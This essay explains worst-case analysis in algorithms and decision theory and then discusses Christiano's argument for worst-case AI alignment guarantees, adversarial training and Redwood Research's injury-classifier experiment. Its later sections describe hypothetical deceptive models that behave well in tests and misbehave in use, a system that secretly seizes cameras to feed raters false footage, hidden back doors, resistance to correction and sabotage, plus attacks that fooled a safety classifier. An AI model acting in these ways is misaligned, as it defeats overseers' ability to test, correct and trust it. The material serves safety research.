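# Worst-case analysis and Paul Christiano's case for worst-case alignment guarantees

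## Worst-case analysis and robust optimization

Worst-case analysis judges an algorithm by its performance on the least favorable input it could receive. It has been the default standard in theoretical computer science for more than half a century, and statisticians and engineers use similar methods to make decisions when they don't know the probabilities. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what their developers intend), later applied the standard to AI systems that could cause irreversible harm. The main objections to worst-case analysis also predate the field of AI alignment.

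T(A, z) is the cost of algorithm A on input z, usually a number of steps. The worst-case cost at size n is the largest value of T(A, z) over all inputs z of size n. The average-case cost is the expected value of T(A, z) when z is drawn from a probability distribution, so it depends on the distribution. Roughgarden (2020), in *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)*, treats the worst case as a modeling choice. Almost any two algorithms each beat the other on some inputs, so an analyst who wants to rank them has to summarize each one's costs across inputs, and taking the maximum is one way to do it. More generally, a worst-case guarantee holds for every input in a stated set, so its usefulness depends heavily on which inputs the set includes.

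### Quicksort

Quicksort, a widely used sorting method, shows how far apart the two running times can be. It picks one item as the pivot, compares every other item with it, puts the smaller ones in front and the larger ones behind, and then does the same to each of the two shorter lists. Suppose it always picks the first item, and the list of n items is already in order. The pivot is then the smallest item, so nothing goes in front of it, and n − 1 comparisons shorten the list by only one item. The next round takes n − 2 comparisons, the one after that n − 3, and so on, for a total of n(n − 1)/2, which is about 500 billion for a million items.

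The same program is fast on randomly shuffled lists. Tony Hoare, who invented it, proved in 1962 that its expected running time on them grows only as n log n (Roughgarden 2020, *Distributional Analysis*). An analyst who averaged over shuffled lists would therefore approve of the first-item pivot. But many lists that people need to sort are already nearly sorted (Goemans 2015, *Randomized Median Finding and Quicksort*). This is a small example of distributional shift, a difference between the inputs a system was trained on (or, here, the inputs its analyst assumed) and those it receives in use.

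Choosing each pivot at random removes the problem. The program compares the items of rank i and rank j only if one of them becomes a pivot before any item ranked between them, which happens with probability 2/(j − i + 1). Adding these probabilities over all pairs gives an expected total of at most 2n ln n comparisons, or about 28 million for a million items. Stanford's *Randomized Algorithms and Quicksort* (2026) stresses that this average is over the program's own random choices, not over the inputs. The bound therefore holds for sorted lists, reversed lists and any list an adversary might prepare, provided the adversary cannot predict the pivots. An unlucky series of pivots could still require 500 billion comparisons, but no list makes that likely.

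### Why theorists prefer worst-case bounds

Worst-case analysis is attractive because it doesn't require a model of the inputs. *Analysis*, a set of University of Washington lecture slides, begins its objections to average-case analysis with the question "Over what probability distribution?", which often has no good answer. For example, someone who writes the default sorting routine for a programming language doesn't know what people will sort with it. An algorithm tuned to an assumed distribution can also perform badly when the assumption is wrong, which Roughgarden compares to overfitting.

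Worst-case bounds also hold when an adversary chooses the inputs. Hash tables, which programs use to look things up, are very fast on average but very slow on some carefully chosen inputs. *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks* shows how an attacker can compute such inputs and overload a machine with little traffic, and demonstrates the attack on two versions of the Perl programming language. The average-case analysis of the hash table was correct, but it gave no protection because the attacker chose the distribution of inputs.

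The least obvious advantage of worst-case analysis is that polynomial time bounds still hold when algorithms are combined. If a program makes a polynomial number of calls (n², say, or n³) to a subroutine that itself takes polynomial time, the whole program takes polynomial time. Average running times do not combine as well. Bogdanov and Trevisan's *Average-Case Complexity* (2008) describes an algorithm that takes n² steps on every input of length n except one, on which it takes 2ⁿ. With 2ⁿ equally likely inputs, the slow one adds about one step to the average. If the algorithm is simulated on a different kind of machine that squares every running time, the slow input takes 4ⁿ steps and adds 2ⁿ to the average. The expected time is then exponential instead of polynomial, even though the change of machine ought not to matter.

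Leonid Levin found a definition of average-case efficiency that avoids the squaring problem. An algorithm is efficient on average if the probability that it runs longer than T is at most a polynomial in n divided by some fixed power of T, so very long runs must be correspondingly rare. Even under this definition, an average-case bound on a subroutine covers only one distribution of inputs, and the program that calls the subroutine may supply a different one.

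### The simplex method and smoothed analysis

Linear programming is the standard example of a problem where worst-case analysis predicts practice badly. The task is to make a linear quantity, such as profit, as large as possible under linear constraints, such as limits on labor and materials. The constraints define a many-sided solid, and if there is a best solution, there is usually one at a corner. The simplex method, which George Dantzig proposed in the 1940s, moves from corner to neighboring corner, improving the solution as it goes, until no neighbor is better. In practice the number of steps (pivots) grows roughly in proportion to the dimensions of the problem, and the method routinely solves problems with millions of variables.

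In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty constructed problems on which the simplex method is impractically slow. Each problem has d variables. The first lies between 0 and 1, and each later one lies between ε times its predecessor and 1 minus ε times its predecessor, where ε is a fixed number between 0 and 1/2. The goal is to maximize the last variable. If ε were zero, the constraints would form an ordinary cube. A positive ε tilts the faces slightly, and a standard rule for choosing the next corner then leads the method through exponentially many of the cube's 2ᵈ corners. With 50 variables, the cube has about a million billion corners.

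Anyone who went by worst-case bounds alone would have switched to the ellipsoid method, the first algorithm to solve every linear program in polynomial time. It is much slower than simplex in practice. (Interior-point methods, which came five years later, do well on both counts, so the worst-case standard was not useless as a goal.)

Average-case analysis did not settle the matter either, since random linear programs look nothing like the structured ones that people actually solve. Spielman and Teng (2001), in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, proposed a mixture of the two. An adversary picks any input at all, and then nature adds a little random noise. The smoothed cost is the largest expected cost the adversary can bring about:

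max over z of E[T(A, z + σg)]

Here g is Gaussian noise and σ sets its size. As σ shrinks to zero, the measure becomes the worst case, and when the noise is much larger than the input, it becomes an average case. In a later overview, also titled *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, Spielman and Teng explain the name by describing a plot of running time over all inputs. The measure is the height of the highest peak that remains after the plot is blurred. Blurring mostly removes the peak from a bad input surrounded by good ones.

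Spielman and Teng proved that a simplex method has polynomial smoothed complexity, though their bound grew as σ⁻³⁰d⁵⁵n⁸⁶ for noise of size σ, d variables and n constraints. Bach and Huiberts (2025), in *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method*, reduced it to the order of σ^(−1/2) · d^(11/4) · (log n)^(7/4) pivots, plus a term that does not depend on the noise. Halving the noise multiplied the original bound by about a billion, but it raises the new one by only about 41 percent. They also proved that on certain noisy problems with an enormous number of constraints, every simplex method needs on the order of σ^(−1/2) · d^(1/2) pivots, up to a logarithmic factor. The upper and lower bounds therefore nearly match in their dependence on the noise, but a gap remains in the power of d.

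Bach and Huiberts are among those who doubt that any of this explains the speed of simplex in practice. In *Beyond Smoothed Analysis* (Bach, Black and colleagues, 2025), they and two coauthors observe that in most practical linear programs fewer than 0.1 percent of the coefficients are nonzero, whereas Gaussian noise makes every coefficient nonzero. If one adds noise only to the nonzero entries, a Klee-Minty cube with ε = 1/4 still forces exponentially many steps under the same pivot rule. They instead model the software as well as the data, including the small numerical tolerances that all good simplex programs allow, and prove a polynomial bound for this model.

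Roughgarden generalizes the complaint, arguing that worst-case analysis can be far too pessimistic about an algorithm's performance, can rank algorithms wrongly, and offers no way to describe real data. Its only implicit model of data is Murphy's law, under which the input is always the worst one for whichever algorithm is used. He calls this model "rather paranoid and incoherent" outside security applications.

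His own example of a remedy concerns a computer's cache, a small, fast memory that has to discard one page of data to make room for another. For every fixed discarding rule, some sequence of requests makes the cache miss every time, so all the rules are equally bad under plain worst-case analysis. But real programs tend to reuse data they used recently. Susanne Albers and colleagues accounted for this by limiting how many different pages can occur in any stretch of requests. If every stretch of n requests contains at most about √n different pages, then discarding the least recently used page keeps the long-run miss rate below 1 percent with a cache of 10,000 pages. This is still a worst-case guarantee, but only over request sequences that satisfy the limit.

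### Maximin and minimax regret

Decision theorists have the same argument about actions and states of the world. In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald developed the maximin rule, which is to choose the action whose worst outcome is least bad. In 1951 Leonard Savage proposed minimax regret, which is to choose the action whose largest regret is smallest. An action's regret in a given state is the difference between the best payoff available in that state and the action's payoff. The two rules can favor different actions even when there are only two actions and two states.

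| Action | Payoff in state 1 | Payoff in state 2 | Worst payoff | Largest regret | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3.5 |

Maximin picks B because its worst payoff is 3, while A's is 0. Minimax regret picks A because choosing A means missing out on at most 3 (in state 2), while choosing B could mean missing out on 6 (in state 1). A also has the higher average at even odds, and whenever the probability of state 1 is above one third. A strict follower of maximin takes B even when state 1 is 99 percent likely and the averages are 9.9 for A and 3.99 for B. This looks like a mistake if one trusts the 99 percent, but Wald's rule is meant for people who have no probabilities they can trust.

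Minimax regret is odd in a different way, because adding an action that isn't chosen can change the choice among the others. If a third action, C, pays 0 in state 1 and 8 in state 2, the largest regrets become 8 for A, 6 for B and 10 for C, so the choice moves from A to B.

Whether the rules disagree also depends on how bad the bad outcome is. If A's payoff of 0 in the earlier example is replaced with −1,000, all three rules favor B at even odds, and the average favors B unless the probability of state 2 is below roughly 0.6 percent. When one outcome is ruinous enough, someone who calculates averages and someone who looks only at the worst case will mostly choose the same action, unless the ruinous state is very improbable.

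### Robust optimization and the price of robustness

Robust optimization is maximin for engineers, with costs in place of payoffs. One chooses a decision x to

minimize over x the maximum over u in U of f(x, u)

where f is the cost, u stands for everything the decision-maker does not know, and U, the uncertainty set, contains the values of u that the decision must withstand. Constraints get the same treatment. As NEOS Guide's *Robust Optimization* puts it in symbols, a limit holds for every value in the set exactly when it holds at the maximum over the set.

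Robust optimization is useful because a solution that is optimal for the given data can fail when the data are slightly wrong. Bach and colleagues repeat an example from the robust optimization literature, a linear program called PILOT4, in which one constraint has coefficients such as −15.79081 and −8.598819. If each of these coefficients changes by a random amount as small as 0.1 percent, the originally optimal solution violates the constraint by 150 percent on average.

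Protecting against uncertainty means giving up some performance, a loss that Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim called "the price of robustness" in a 2004 paper of that title. They let each uncertain number vary within a range but assume that at most Γ of them reach their worst values together. Imagine a van that can carry 1,000 kilograms, and parcels labelled 10 kilograms that may weigh anything from 9 to 11. Someone who trusts the labels loads 100 parcels, and if the errors are as likely to be high as low, the van is overweight about half the time. Someone who guards against every parcel being heavy loads 90. Setting Γ to 30 allows 97 parcels, since 970 kilograms plus 30 is exactly 1,000. If the errors are also independent, a standard probability bound puts the chance of an overweight van below 1 percent, so leaving out three parcels gives nearly as much protection as leaving out ten.

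But that calculation relies on independence. If the depot's scale reads low, every parcel may weigh 11 kilograms, and the 97 parcels come to 1,067. The driver with 90 parcels is still within the limit, at 990. The choice of U determines which cases the guarantee covers and how many parcels the driver must leave behind to get it, but no one can work out from the mathematics alone whether the scale is broken.

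### Distributionally robust learning

Ordinary machine learning minimizes the average loss (a numerical measure of error) on the training data, which makes it an average-case method. Distributionally robust learning puts a set of distributions where robust optimization has a set of values. The designer picks a measure of distance and a radius, and trains the model to

minimize over θ the maximum over Q near P of the expected loss under Q

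where θ stands for the model's adjustable parameters and P for the training distribution. At radius zero this is ordinary training. A larger radius buys protection against more kinds of distributional shift, usually at some cost in performance on P itself.

Suppose a classifier is wrong on 2 percent of cases from a group that supplies 95 percent of the data, and on 40 percent of cases from a group that supplies the rest. Its average error is 3.9 percent. If the smaller group's share could rise to 20 percent in use, the worst-case average error is 9.6 percent. If the share could be anything, the worst case is 40 percent, and training to minimize it means mainly reducing errors on the smaller group.

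Each distribution in the set is still judged by its average loss, which rare failures can have little effect on. Suppose the set contains every distribution that gives no input more than ten times its training probability. A failure that occurs once in a million cases in training then occurs at most once in 100,000 under the worst of these distributions, and it will hardly affect training unless its loss is enormous. An input that never occurs under P gets no weight. Other measures of distance allow the inputs themselves to change a little, which brings the method close to the min-max training of neural networks. Even then, the set doesn't cover inputs quite unlike the training data unless the designer makes it very large and accepts worse average performance. Such unfamiliar inputs are among the ones Christiano was worried about.

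## Christiano's argument for worst-case guarantees

Christiano's case for worst-case guarantees rests on a model of machine learning he described in 2016, in which some mistakes must never happen even once. In 2018 he argued that powerful AI systems will need this kind of assurance. Since then he has set part of the problem aside to work on an easier part first, and other researchers have questioned whether the guarantees are necessary.

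### Learning with catastrophes

Christiano called the 2016 model "learning with catastrophes". He defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that people are not willing to let it happen even once. His example is a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 miles per hour in a residential area and hits a pedestrian. A system that learns only from its own mistakes would have to hit someone before it could learn not to.

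In Christiano's model, an AI agent goes through a series of episodes. Each episode produces a reward between 0 and 1 and a transcript of everything the agent observed and did. During training, the developers can also consult an oracle, which judges whether a transcript is catastrophic. For a weak system, the oracle could be a quality-assurance analyst. For a powerful one, Christiano wants a team of people and AI systems that is more competent than the agent, because a person alone might not recognize a harmful action. The oracle can judge invented transcripts as well as real ones, so a self-driving car's training can start before it goes on the road. Developers can't consult the oracle while the car is driving, because nobody has time to review each turn of the wheel.

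The oracle should label a transcript catastrophic only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision in response to plausible observations that people could fairly expect it to handle. One catastrophe in a real episode means immediate failure. Christiano scores a learning algorithm separately on its probability of catastrophic failure and its total reward if no catastrophe happens, so good driving on ordinary days can't make up for killing a pedestrian.

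He also assumes that some policy (a rule for choosing actions) never produces a catastrophic transcript, no matter what the environment does. Under that assumption, a simple procedure will "harden" any competent learning algorithm. Before each episode, the developers run the agent in every possible environment. If they find a catastrophic transcript, they add it to the training data with a reward of −1 and start the search again. The process must end, because the number of corrections can't exceed the number of episodes plus the time needed to learn the best catastrophe-free policy.

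The search grows exponentially with the number of observations. If an episode contains just 100 yes-or-no observations, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of them, and a computer that checked a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years. Christiano proposes using an adversary instead, a second AI system that learns to find inputs on which the first one fails.

A commenter on Christiano's post pointed out that the assumption of a catastrophe-free policy is fairly strong. If the environment can do anything a computer can and the oracle evaluates only outcomes, then for every observation the oracle would classify as catastrophic, some environment produces it whatever the agent does, so no policy is safe. Either the model has to limit what the environment can do, or the oracle has to evaluate the agent's actions. Christiano's requirement of a bad decision suggests the second option,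 which seems right, but it makes the guarantee narrower than it first sounds, because a car that never makes a catastrophic decision can still be in a fatal crash if a truck runs a red light.

### The 2018 argument

In a February 2018 post on techniques for optimizing worst-case performance, Christiano explained why he thought alignment depended on this problem. If a powerful AI system fails catastrophically, it may quickly cause irreversible damage. Good average performance on the training distribution doesn't prevent this, because the failure may be very unlikely or occur only on unfamiliar inputs. So developers need to know that the system will never fail too badly. Christiano thought the difficulty of achieving this was one of the most likely reasons that alignment might be impossible for systems built with roughly today's methods.

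Later theoretical work supports the claim about averages. Developers commonly train a reward function, which is a model of what people want, on a dataset and then train an AI system to score well on that function. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* shows that a worst-case safety guarantee is impossible for this method in many reasonable settings. A reward function can be accurate on nearly all of its data and still overrate some rare behavior, and training the AI system on that function can make the behavior common. This result about basic reward learning is weak evidence that developers need something more before they deploy such systems where mistakes would be very harmful.

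Christiano seeks worst-case guarantees against malign failures, but not against benign ones. In a benign failure, the system performs poorly because it meets a situation it doesn't know how to handle. It may behave erratically, or an attacker may exploit it as they would a security hole. Benign failures can be extremely dangerous when the stakes are high, but Christiano thinks it is neither necessary nor possible to eliminate them in the worst case. In a malign failure, the system stays competent and applies its intelligence to a goal that nobody intended. Malign failures consistently work against human values, while the effects of incompetence are not systematically for or against them. He thinks malign failures are also less likely than benign ones, and perhaps avoidable even in the worst case.

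The distinction is not always clear. Suppose a system predicts a person's preferences and then searches through all possible strategies for the one that best satisfies the prediction. If the prediction is slightly wrong, the search will favor strategies that exploit the error, so a small amount of incompetence can lead to malign behavior. Christiano hoped to sharpen the distinction by aiming for corrigible systems, which accept correction and help people stay in control, instead of systems that always do what is best. He called this hope "highly speculative".

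In an updated version of the post, he described the minimum standard as acceptable behavior. Evan Hubinger, who developed the idea with Christiano's guidance, quotes its two conditions in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019). The first is that people can be happy with a model that always behaves acceptably and earns a high reward on average, and the second is that requiring acceptable behavior all the time does not make a hard task much harder. An honest mistake is acceptable, and so is doing nothing interesting. A programming assistant behaves acceptably if it writes a buggy login page by mistake, but not if it deliberately hides a back door in the page.

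These conditions are in tension. A model can meet a standard that is too loose and still do terrible things, but it must give up much of its usefulness to meet one that is too strict. Christiano's optimism depends on a suitable standard existing between the two, which the 2018 argument does not establish.

Christiano thought his techniques were much more likely to work if the overseer, the person or team that judges whether an output is catastrophic, was significantly smarter than the model in training. He hoped to achieve this through amplification, in which people answer hard questions by calling on AI assistants many times. A strong enough overseer could recognize a malign failure when shown one, though it might also need a way to find out what the model knew when it acted. Developers would then need to find a model that never gives an output the overseer would judge catastrophically bad.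 Christiano suspected that earlier researchers were so pessimistic about reliability partly because they imagined people overseeing models much smarter than themselves.

He suggested three ways to look for such a model: adversarial training, verification and transparency. All three seemed very difficult to him, but he had seen no convincing reason to think they must fail.

### What clean tests can show

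It might seem that enough testing would do instead, at least if the system meets the same kinds of inputs in use as it did in testing. Hubinger works out how much assurance this would give. Suppose a model behaves acceptably with some unknown probability p each time, independently of the other times. It passes n tests without a failure, and people then use it m times. If every value of p seemed equally likely before the tests (a uniform prior), the chance that all m uses go well is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). The chance of at least one failure is therefore

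m / (n + m + 1)

After a million clean tests, the risk of at least one failure is about 1 percent over 10,000 uses and about 50 percent over a million. Keeping the risk at 1 percent takes about 99 clean tests for every use, which is hard to do for a system that millions of people use every day.

Hubinger calls the uniform prior conservative, and the answer depends heavily on it. Suppose someone believed before the tests that there was a 50 percent chance the model never fails, and spread the other 50 percent evenly over p. After a million clean tests, they would put the chance of a failure in the next million uses at about one in two million. Whether that confidence is reasonable depends on their reasons for the initial 50 percent. The tests can't distinguish a model that never fails from one that fails once in a million times. The second model has a 37 percent chance of passing a million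 tests, and then a 63 percent chance of failing at least once in the next million uses.

The case of a deceptive model is another reason to take the 50 percent seriously. Suppose a model whose goal is to misbehave at least once in use can't tell tests from real use, and so misbehaves at random. If it misbehaves too often, the tests catch it, but if it does so too rarely, it may never misbehave in use. Hubinger calculates that if the model picks the best rate for its goal and passes the tests, its chance of misbehaving in use is m/(n + m), almost exactly what the uniform prior gives. Developers are worse off if the model can tell tests from real use, perhaps by checking the date, because it can then pass every test and misbehave at any time in use.

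The risk is much lower if real harm requires several failures. In Hubinger's approximation, requiring two failures instead of one cuts a 1 percent risk to roughly 0.01 percent. Retraining during use can help in the same way, by correcting the system before failures add up, but it can't undo the harm if a single action is irreversible.

### Low-stakes alignment

In 2021 Christiano used a similar observation to split alignment into two problems. One is aligning AI in low-stakes settings, where no small number of decisions matters much, so people care only about the system's average performance over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. A setting is low-stakes only if, among other things, AI systems cannot corrupt their training or take control before the next retraining. The other problem is handling catastrophes.

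Let ρ be the most that any single decision can cost, assuming the system behaves well afterward. Let k be the delay, counted in decisions, before the developers can retrain on what has happened, and let T be the total number of decisions. The goal in the low-stakes setting is to lose, in comparison with an aligned system, no more than an amount of order

ρk√T

If ρ is 1, k is 10 and T is a million, then ignoring constants the total loss is 10,000, or 0.01 per decision. With 100 million decisions, it is 0.001 per decision. When the inputs change, the system may do badly for a while, but retraining restores its performance. The total loss from these adjustments grows more slowly than the number of decisions, so developers can tolerate distributional shift.

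Christiano argues that such a bound is reasonable to expect, but he doesn't claim to have proved it for real systems. The standard theorem covers only convex problems, in which the loss surface is shaped like a bowl, and the loss surfaces of neural networks are not. He also assumes that the training objective measures how bad each decision actually is. Finding an objective that does this well enough is the problem he wanted to isolate. He worked on it first partly because he could define the low-stakes setting precisely and did not yet know how to do the same for catastrophes.

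The bound tells developers nothing when a single decision can cost everything. Suppose the million decisions are worth 1 each, but any one of them could destroy the whole million. Then ρ is a million and the bound on the loss is 10 billion, 10,000 times as much as there is to lose. The reasoning behind it fails too, because it relies on people being around to retrain the system after a mistake. (Low-stakes settings aren't necessarily safe, either. Christiano describes a world in which safeguards prevent any sudden change, but things get worse in thousands of small steps that people don't understand.)

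Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) use this distinction in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which outlines how a company might argue that an AI agent won't sabotage the research it does for them. The agent is trained through debate, in which AI systems argue about whether an answer is correct and a judge decides who won. It works in an offline data center for perhaps 12 hours, long enough to replace a week or two of human work, and sends out something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data center. They keep training the agent throughout its use.

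In their sketch, Buhl and colleagues allow the agent to make mistakes in a small fraction of cases and assume that every mistake is as harmful as possible. They then argue that sabotage would require more bad actions than the agent could take in one run. Allowing for mistakes that training never removes adds a term proportional to T to Christiano's bound, so their argument needs the error rate to be low as well as stable.

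Two of the sketch's four main claims fail in a high-stakes setting. One, that the setting tolerates some errors, is false by definition. The other, that the error rate stays low during use, fails because retraining after errors occur is no longer enough, so the agent could behave well in training and differently in use. Buhl and colleagues expect that the most dangerous superhuman systems won't be in low-stakes settings, but they hope that earlier systems, under careful conditions, could do alignment research that helps with the later ones. They also consider the whole argument weak with current techniques, even in the low-stakes case.

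### The builder-breaker method

At the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which he founded, Christiano also used worst-case thinking as a research method. In 2021 he described his work as alternating between proposing an algorithm for training an aligned AI system and trying to tell a plausible story in which the algorithm produces a system that strategically deceives people and resists correction. If he found such a story, he changed the algorithm or looked for a new one. He also rejected algorithms that made the system much less competitive than an unaligned one.

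One of his examples starts with an AI system that predicts what cameras will show after each possible plan. People rate the predicted videos, and the system chooses plans whose videos should get high ratings. This fails in a story where the system understands the world better than the raters do and finds a plan that secretly takes control of the cameras and shows everyone pleasant but false footage. Christiano didn't know whether this would ever happen, though he thought it probably would eventually. His method only required the story to be consistent with everything he knew. The next proposal was to give the raters AI assistants that point out what they missed. It fails in a story where the system has knowledge about the world that it can't break down into pieces small enough for the assistants to check.

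Sometimes the story itself fails. In another example, a system predicts everything by simulating the world atom by atom. Christiano noticed that this was impossible, since the simulation would have to include the computer running it. But the same difficulty arose when he replaced the atoms with a less detailed description that people would still find alien.

Christiano estimated a 25–50 percent chance of finding a strategy for which no one could tell a plausible failure story. The estimate covered only success on paper, and he expected years of practical work to follow. Many people told him the estimate was too optimistic, and he admitted that it came mostly from "a soup of optimistic intuitions". One of his better reasons is that theoretical problems often turn out to be either solvable or impossible for a reason that researchers can identify. If every algorithm fails on the same hard case,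 identifying that case would be useful.

Theorists who design algorithms also look for cases that break them, but they can specify those cases exactly, for example by writing down every item in a list that makes quicksort slow. No one can specify a story about the world so completely, and people can reasonably disagree about whether a story is plausible. Christiano thinks this is a real difference, though he compares it to the early days of modern cryptography, when researchers told informal stories about how an eavesdropper might learn a secret and only gradually arrived at precise definitions. The builder-breaker method also differs from a worst-case guarantee about a trained model because it considers every plausible way that training could turn out, rather than the model's inputs.

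More recently, ARC has turned to estimating how often a model will cause a catastrophe, a problem that is easier to state mathematically. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a plan to build an estimator that holds up against adversarial models, and then to train a model until its estimated rate of catastrophe is acceptably small.

### Security mindset and its limits

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on AI alignment, recommends a similar attitude, which he calls security mindset. In essays from 2017, he contrasted it with ordinary paranoia, which leads people to think of possible attacks and block them one at a time. Someone with security mindset wants a design that is secure for a simple reason, with as few assumptions as possible, so that its safety doesn't depend on having thought of every attack.

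Yudkowsky and Christiano both refuse to trust a design just because no one has broken it yet. They differ most in how they treat a project that starts out careless. Yudkowsky's security-minded character thinks such a project is so unlikely to succeed that small improvements aren't worth her time, whereas Christiano works largely by starting with a flawed algorithm and repairing it.

Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, argues in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021) that people conflate several reasons for assuming the worst. One is that something is optimizing against people. If a misaligned AI system proposes actions and ten smart people check them for hidden dangers, the system will probably find something harmful that they miss. Only a tiny fraction of possible actions would be disastrous, but the system is searching for exactly those. Shlegeris thinks Yudkowsky is basically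 right about this case.

Training is different because stochastic gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, doesn't optimize for harm. It adjusts a model in small steps to reduce its errors. If half of the models that training might find were aligned, developers would have about a 50 percent chance of getting an aligned one. The risk therefore depends on how common dangerous models are, not just on whether any exist. Shlegeris admits that he confused these two situations until shortly before he wrote the post.

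A third reason on his list better defends the builder-breaker method. He illustrates it with cryptographers, who assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, even though this is usually false, because a solution for that case also works in easier ones. A failure story can therefore be worth solving even if it is improbable. But it isn't evidence that training will probably go wrong, and readers could easily take it that way.

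### Whether guarantees are necessary

The commenter who questioned Christiano's assumption in the 2016 model also doubted that AI systems need special training to avoid catastrophes. They argued that even a modestly capable corrigible agent would know enough to avoid catastrophes in practice, so aiming for corrigibility alone might be fine if guarantees prove too difficult or expensive. That seems plausible if the system is always corrigible, but developers would still need reason to think it stays corrigible on rare and unfamiliar inputs, which is much of what Christiano wanted a guarantee for.

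Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written a series of essays on solving the alignment problem, makes a more detailed case for a lower standard. In *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), he agrees with Christiano about the basic difficulty, which Carlsmith calls "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers can't safely give an AI system a real chance to take over the world just to see whether it would. They have to train and test it on safe inputs and rely on it to behave well on dangerous ones, where it has a real opportunity to go rogue.

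Carlsmith's plan is to get the system to follow instructions on safe inputs, make sure it isn't faking good behavior there, study how that behavior carries over to dangerous inputs, and give it instructions that rule out going rogue. He thinks the first three parts are deeply difficult and the last comparatively easy. But the system only has to be safe on the dangerous inputs it will actually meet, not on every one that someone could construct. Carlsmith points out that he can be quite confident his best friend wouldn't kill him given the chance, even though the friend has never had the chance and there is no proof of how he would act.

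Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), compares AI systems that have strange motivations to image classifiers. A classifier may be reliable enough for real use, including on pictures unlike its training data, even though people can construct pictures that fool it and wouldn't fool a person. He thinks an AI system with strange motivations could similarly be safe if it reliably refuses to go rogue, even if it doesn't share all of humanity's long-term goals. He is still alarmed by the idea of relying on this in systems smarter than people, and he wants any period of doing so to be short.

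Carlsmith's standard is closer to Christiano's than it may appear. It still demands much more than good average behavior, because a system must behave well on every dangerous input it meets, and one failure could leave no chance to correct it. Carlsmith makes the task easier by requiring good behavior on fewer inputs, and whether that is safe depends on who or what chooses them. Contrived inputs may never come up in ordinary use, but they should be expected if an attacker or another AI system chooses the inputs. The set of inputs also changes as systems improve, since Carlsmith notes that a more capable system has dangerous options in more situations. Developers then have fewer situations in which they can safely test it. For example, even talking at length to a superintelligent system might be dangerous if it is good enough at manipulation.

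## Adversarial training: searching for inputs that cause failure

Developers who want a model that never fails badly can look for its failures before anyone relies on it. In adversarial training, an adversary (a person or a program) searches for inputs on which the model fails. The developers train the model on those inputs, and the adversary then attacks the new version. This replaces the exhaustive search in Christiano's 2016 model with one that is feasible to run, but the adversary may miss some failures.

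### The min-max formula

Much of the early work was on image classifiers. Goodfellow and colleagues (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, added a faint pattern to a picture of a panda. People could hardly see a difference, but the classifier went from 57.7 percent confidence that it was a panda to 99.3 percent confidence that it was a gibbon. To train against such attacks, developers choose the model's parameters θ to

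minimize over θ the average over (x, y) of [max over δ in Δ of L(θ, x + δ, y)]

where x is a picture, y is its correct label, L is the loss, and δ is the adversary's change, which must come from the set Δ. This is robust optimization applied to a neural network. For pictures, Δ usually contains only changes too small to notice. Christiano needs a much larger set, since he is also worried about unfamiliar inputs.

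Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network. The adversary usually raises the loss in small steps until it reaches a time limit or stops making progress. The loss it finds is never higher than the true maximum and may be far lower, so a weak adversary makes a model look safer than it is.

Christiano's main worry is about this gap. Suppose it takes 2ᴺ seconds to find the Nth failure. A year of searching then finds 24 failures, and searching a thousand times as long finds only about ten more. The world is far more complex than any training procedure, so he thought it inevitable that nature would find many kinds of failure that the developers had missed. (Training might also converge slowly or not at all, but he considered that less likely to be fatal.)

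Christiano suggested three ways to make the adversary's task easier. The adversary could concentrate on malign failures and ignore ordinary mistakes. Amplification could make it smarter than the model it attacks. It could also look inside the model, perhaps by sharing most of the model's computation. To show why looking inside matters, he describes a model that predicts whether its current input could have appeared in training, and misbehaves only if it could not. An adversary that sees only good behavior has no clue where to search. *Red Teaming with Mind Reading* (2022) offers some experimental support. Adversaries that could observe a target's internal state did better than those that could not, both in a simulated football game and against GPT-2, an early language model.

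### Redwood Research's experiment

In 2022 Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, tried adversarial training on a deliberately simple problem. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues used a language model that reads three sentences of a story and writes the next one. They counted a new sentence as a catastrophe if it introduced or worsened an injury. A second model, the classifier, estimated the probability that each proposed sentence did so. If the estimate was above a threshold, the system discarded the sentence and tried another.

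The choice of injuries was arbitrary but convenient. Contractors could recognize injuries even though no one could define them formally, so the experiment largely avoided the problem of an overseer who can't judge the model's outputs.

The researchers attacked the classifier in three ways. First, contractors wrote 1,492 examples by hand, trying to describe injuries that the classifier would miss. Then another language model, GPT-3, paraphrased these to produce 12,514 more. Finally, contractors produced 4,904 examples by rewriting existing passages that described injuries, using a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the classifier's score. In an informal trial, one contractor produced a successful attack every 20 minutes with the tool, but only one in three and a half hours without it.

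The filter was already very reliable before any adversarial training. About 2.4 percent of unfiltered continuations were injurious, and the baseline classifier cut this to roughly 0.003 percent by rejecting any sentence with an estimated probability of injury above about 0.2 percent. It rejected more than half of the proposals, but raters liked the results almost as much as unfiltered text because the generator could always write another sentence. Christiano had hoped that requiring acceptable behavior would similarly cause little loss of quality.

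After adversarial training, the estimated failure rate was 0.002 percent. This was not a measurable improvement, because both estimates were based on two missed injuries among 2,447, and both confidence intervals included zero.

The training made the classifier only a little harder to attack. Attackers using the rewriting tool took an average of 26 minutes to find a failure, up from 13. One commenter said that several more doublings might add up to real safety, but suspected that the first was the easiest to achieve. Attacks that beat the final classifier also beat the earlier ones nearly as often, so most of its weaknesses were probably old ones that training had not fixed.

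Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* later concluded that the classifier was not robust and that the team's first announcement had been too positive. After the paper came out, one of the researchers spent about 40 minutes with the rewriting tool and produced a continuation that began "His eyes exploded, and he died instantly". The classifier put the probability of an injury at 0.10 percent, which was low enough to let the continuation through.

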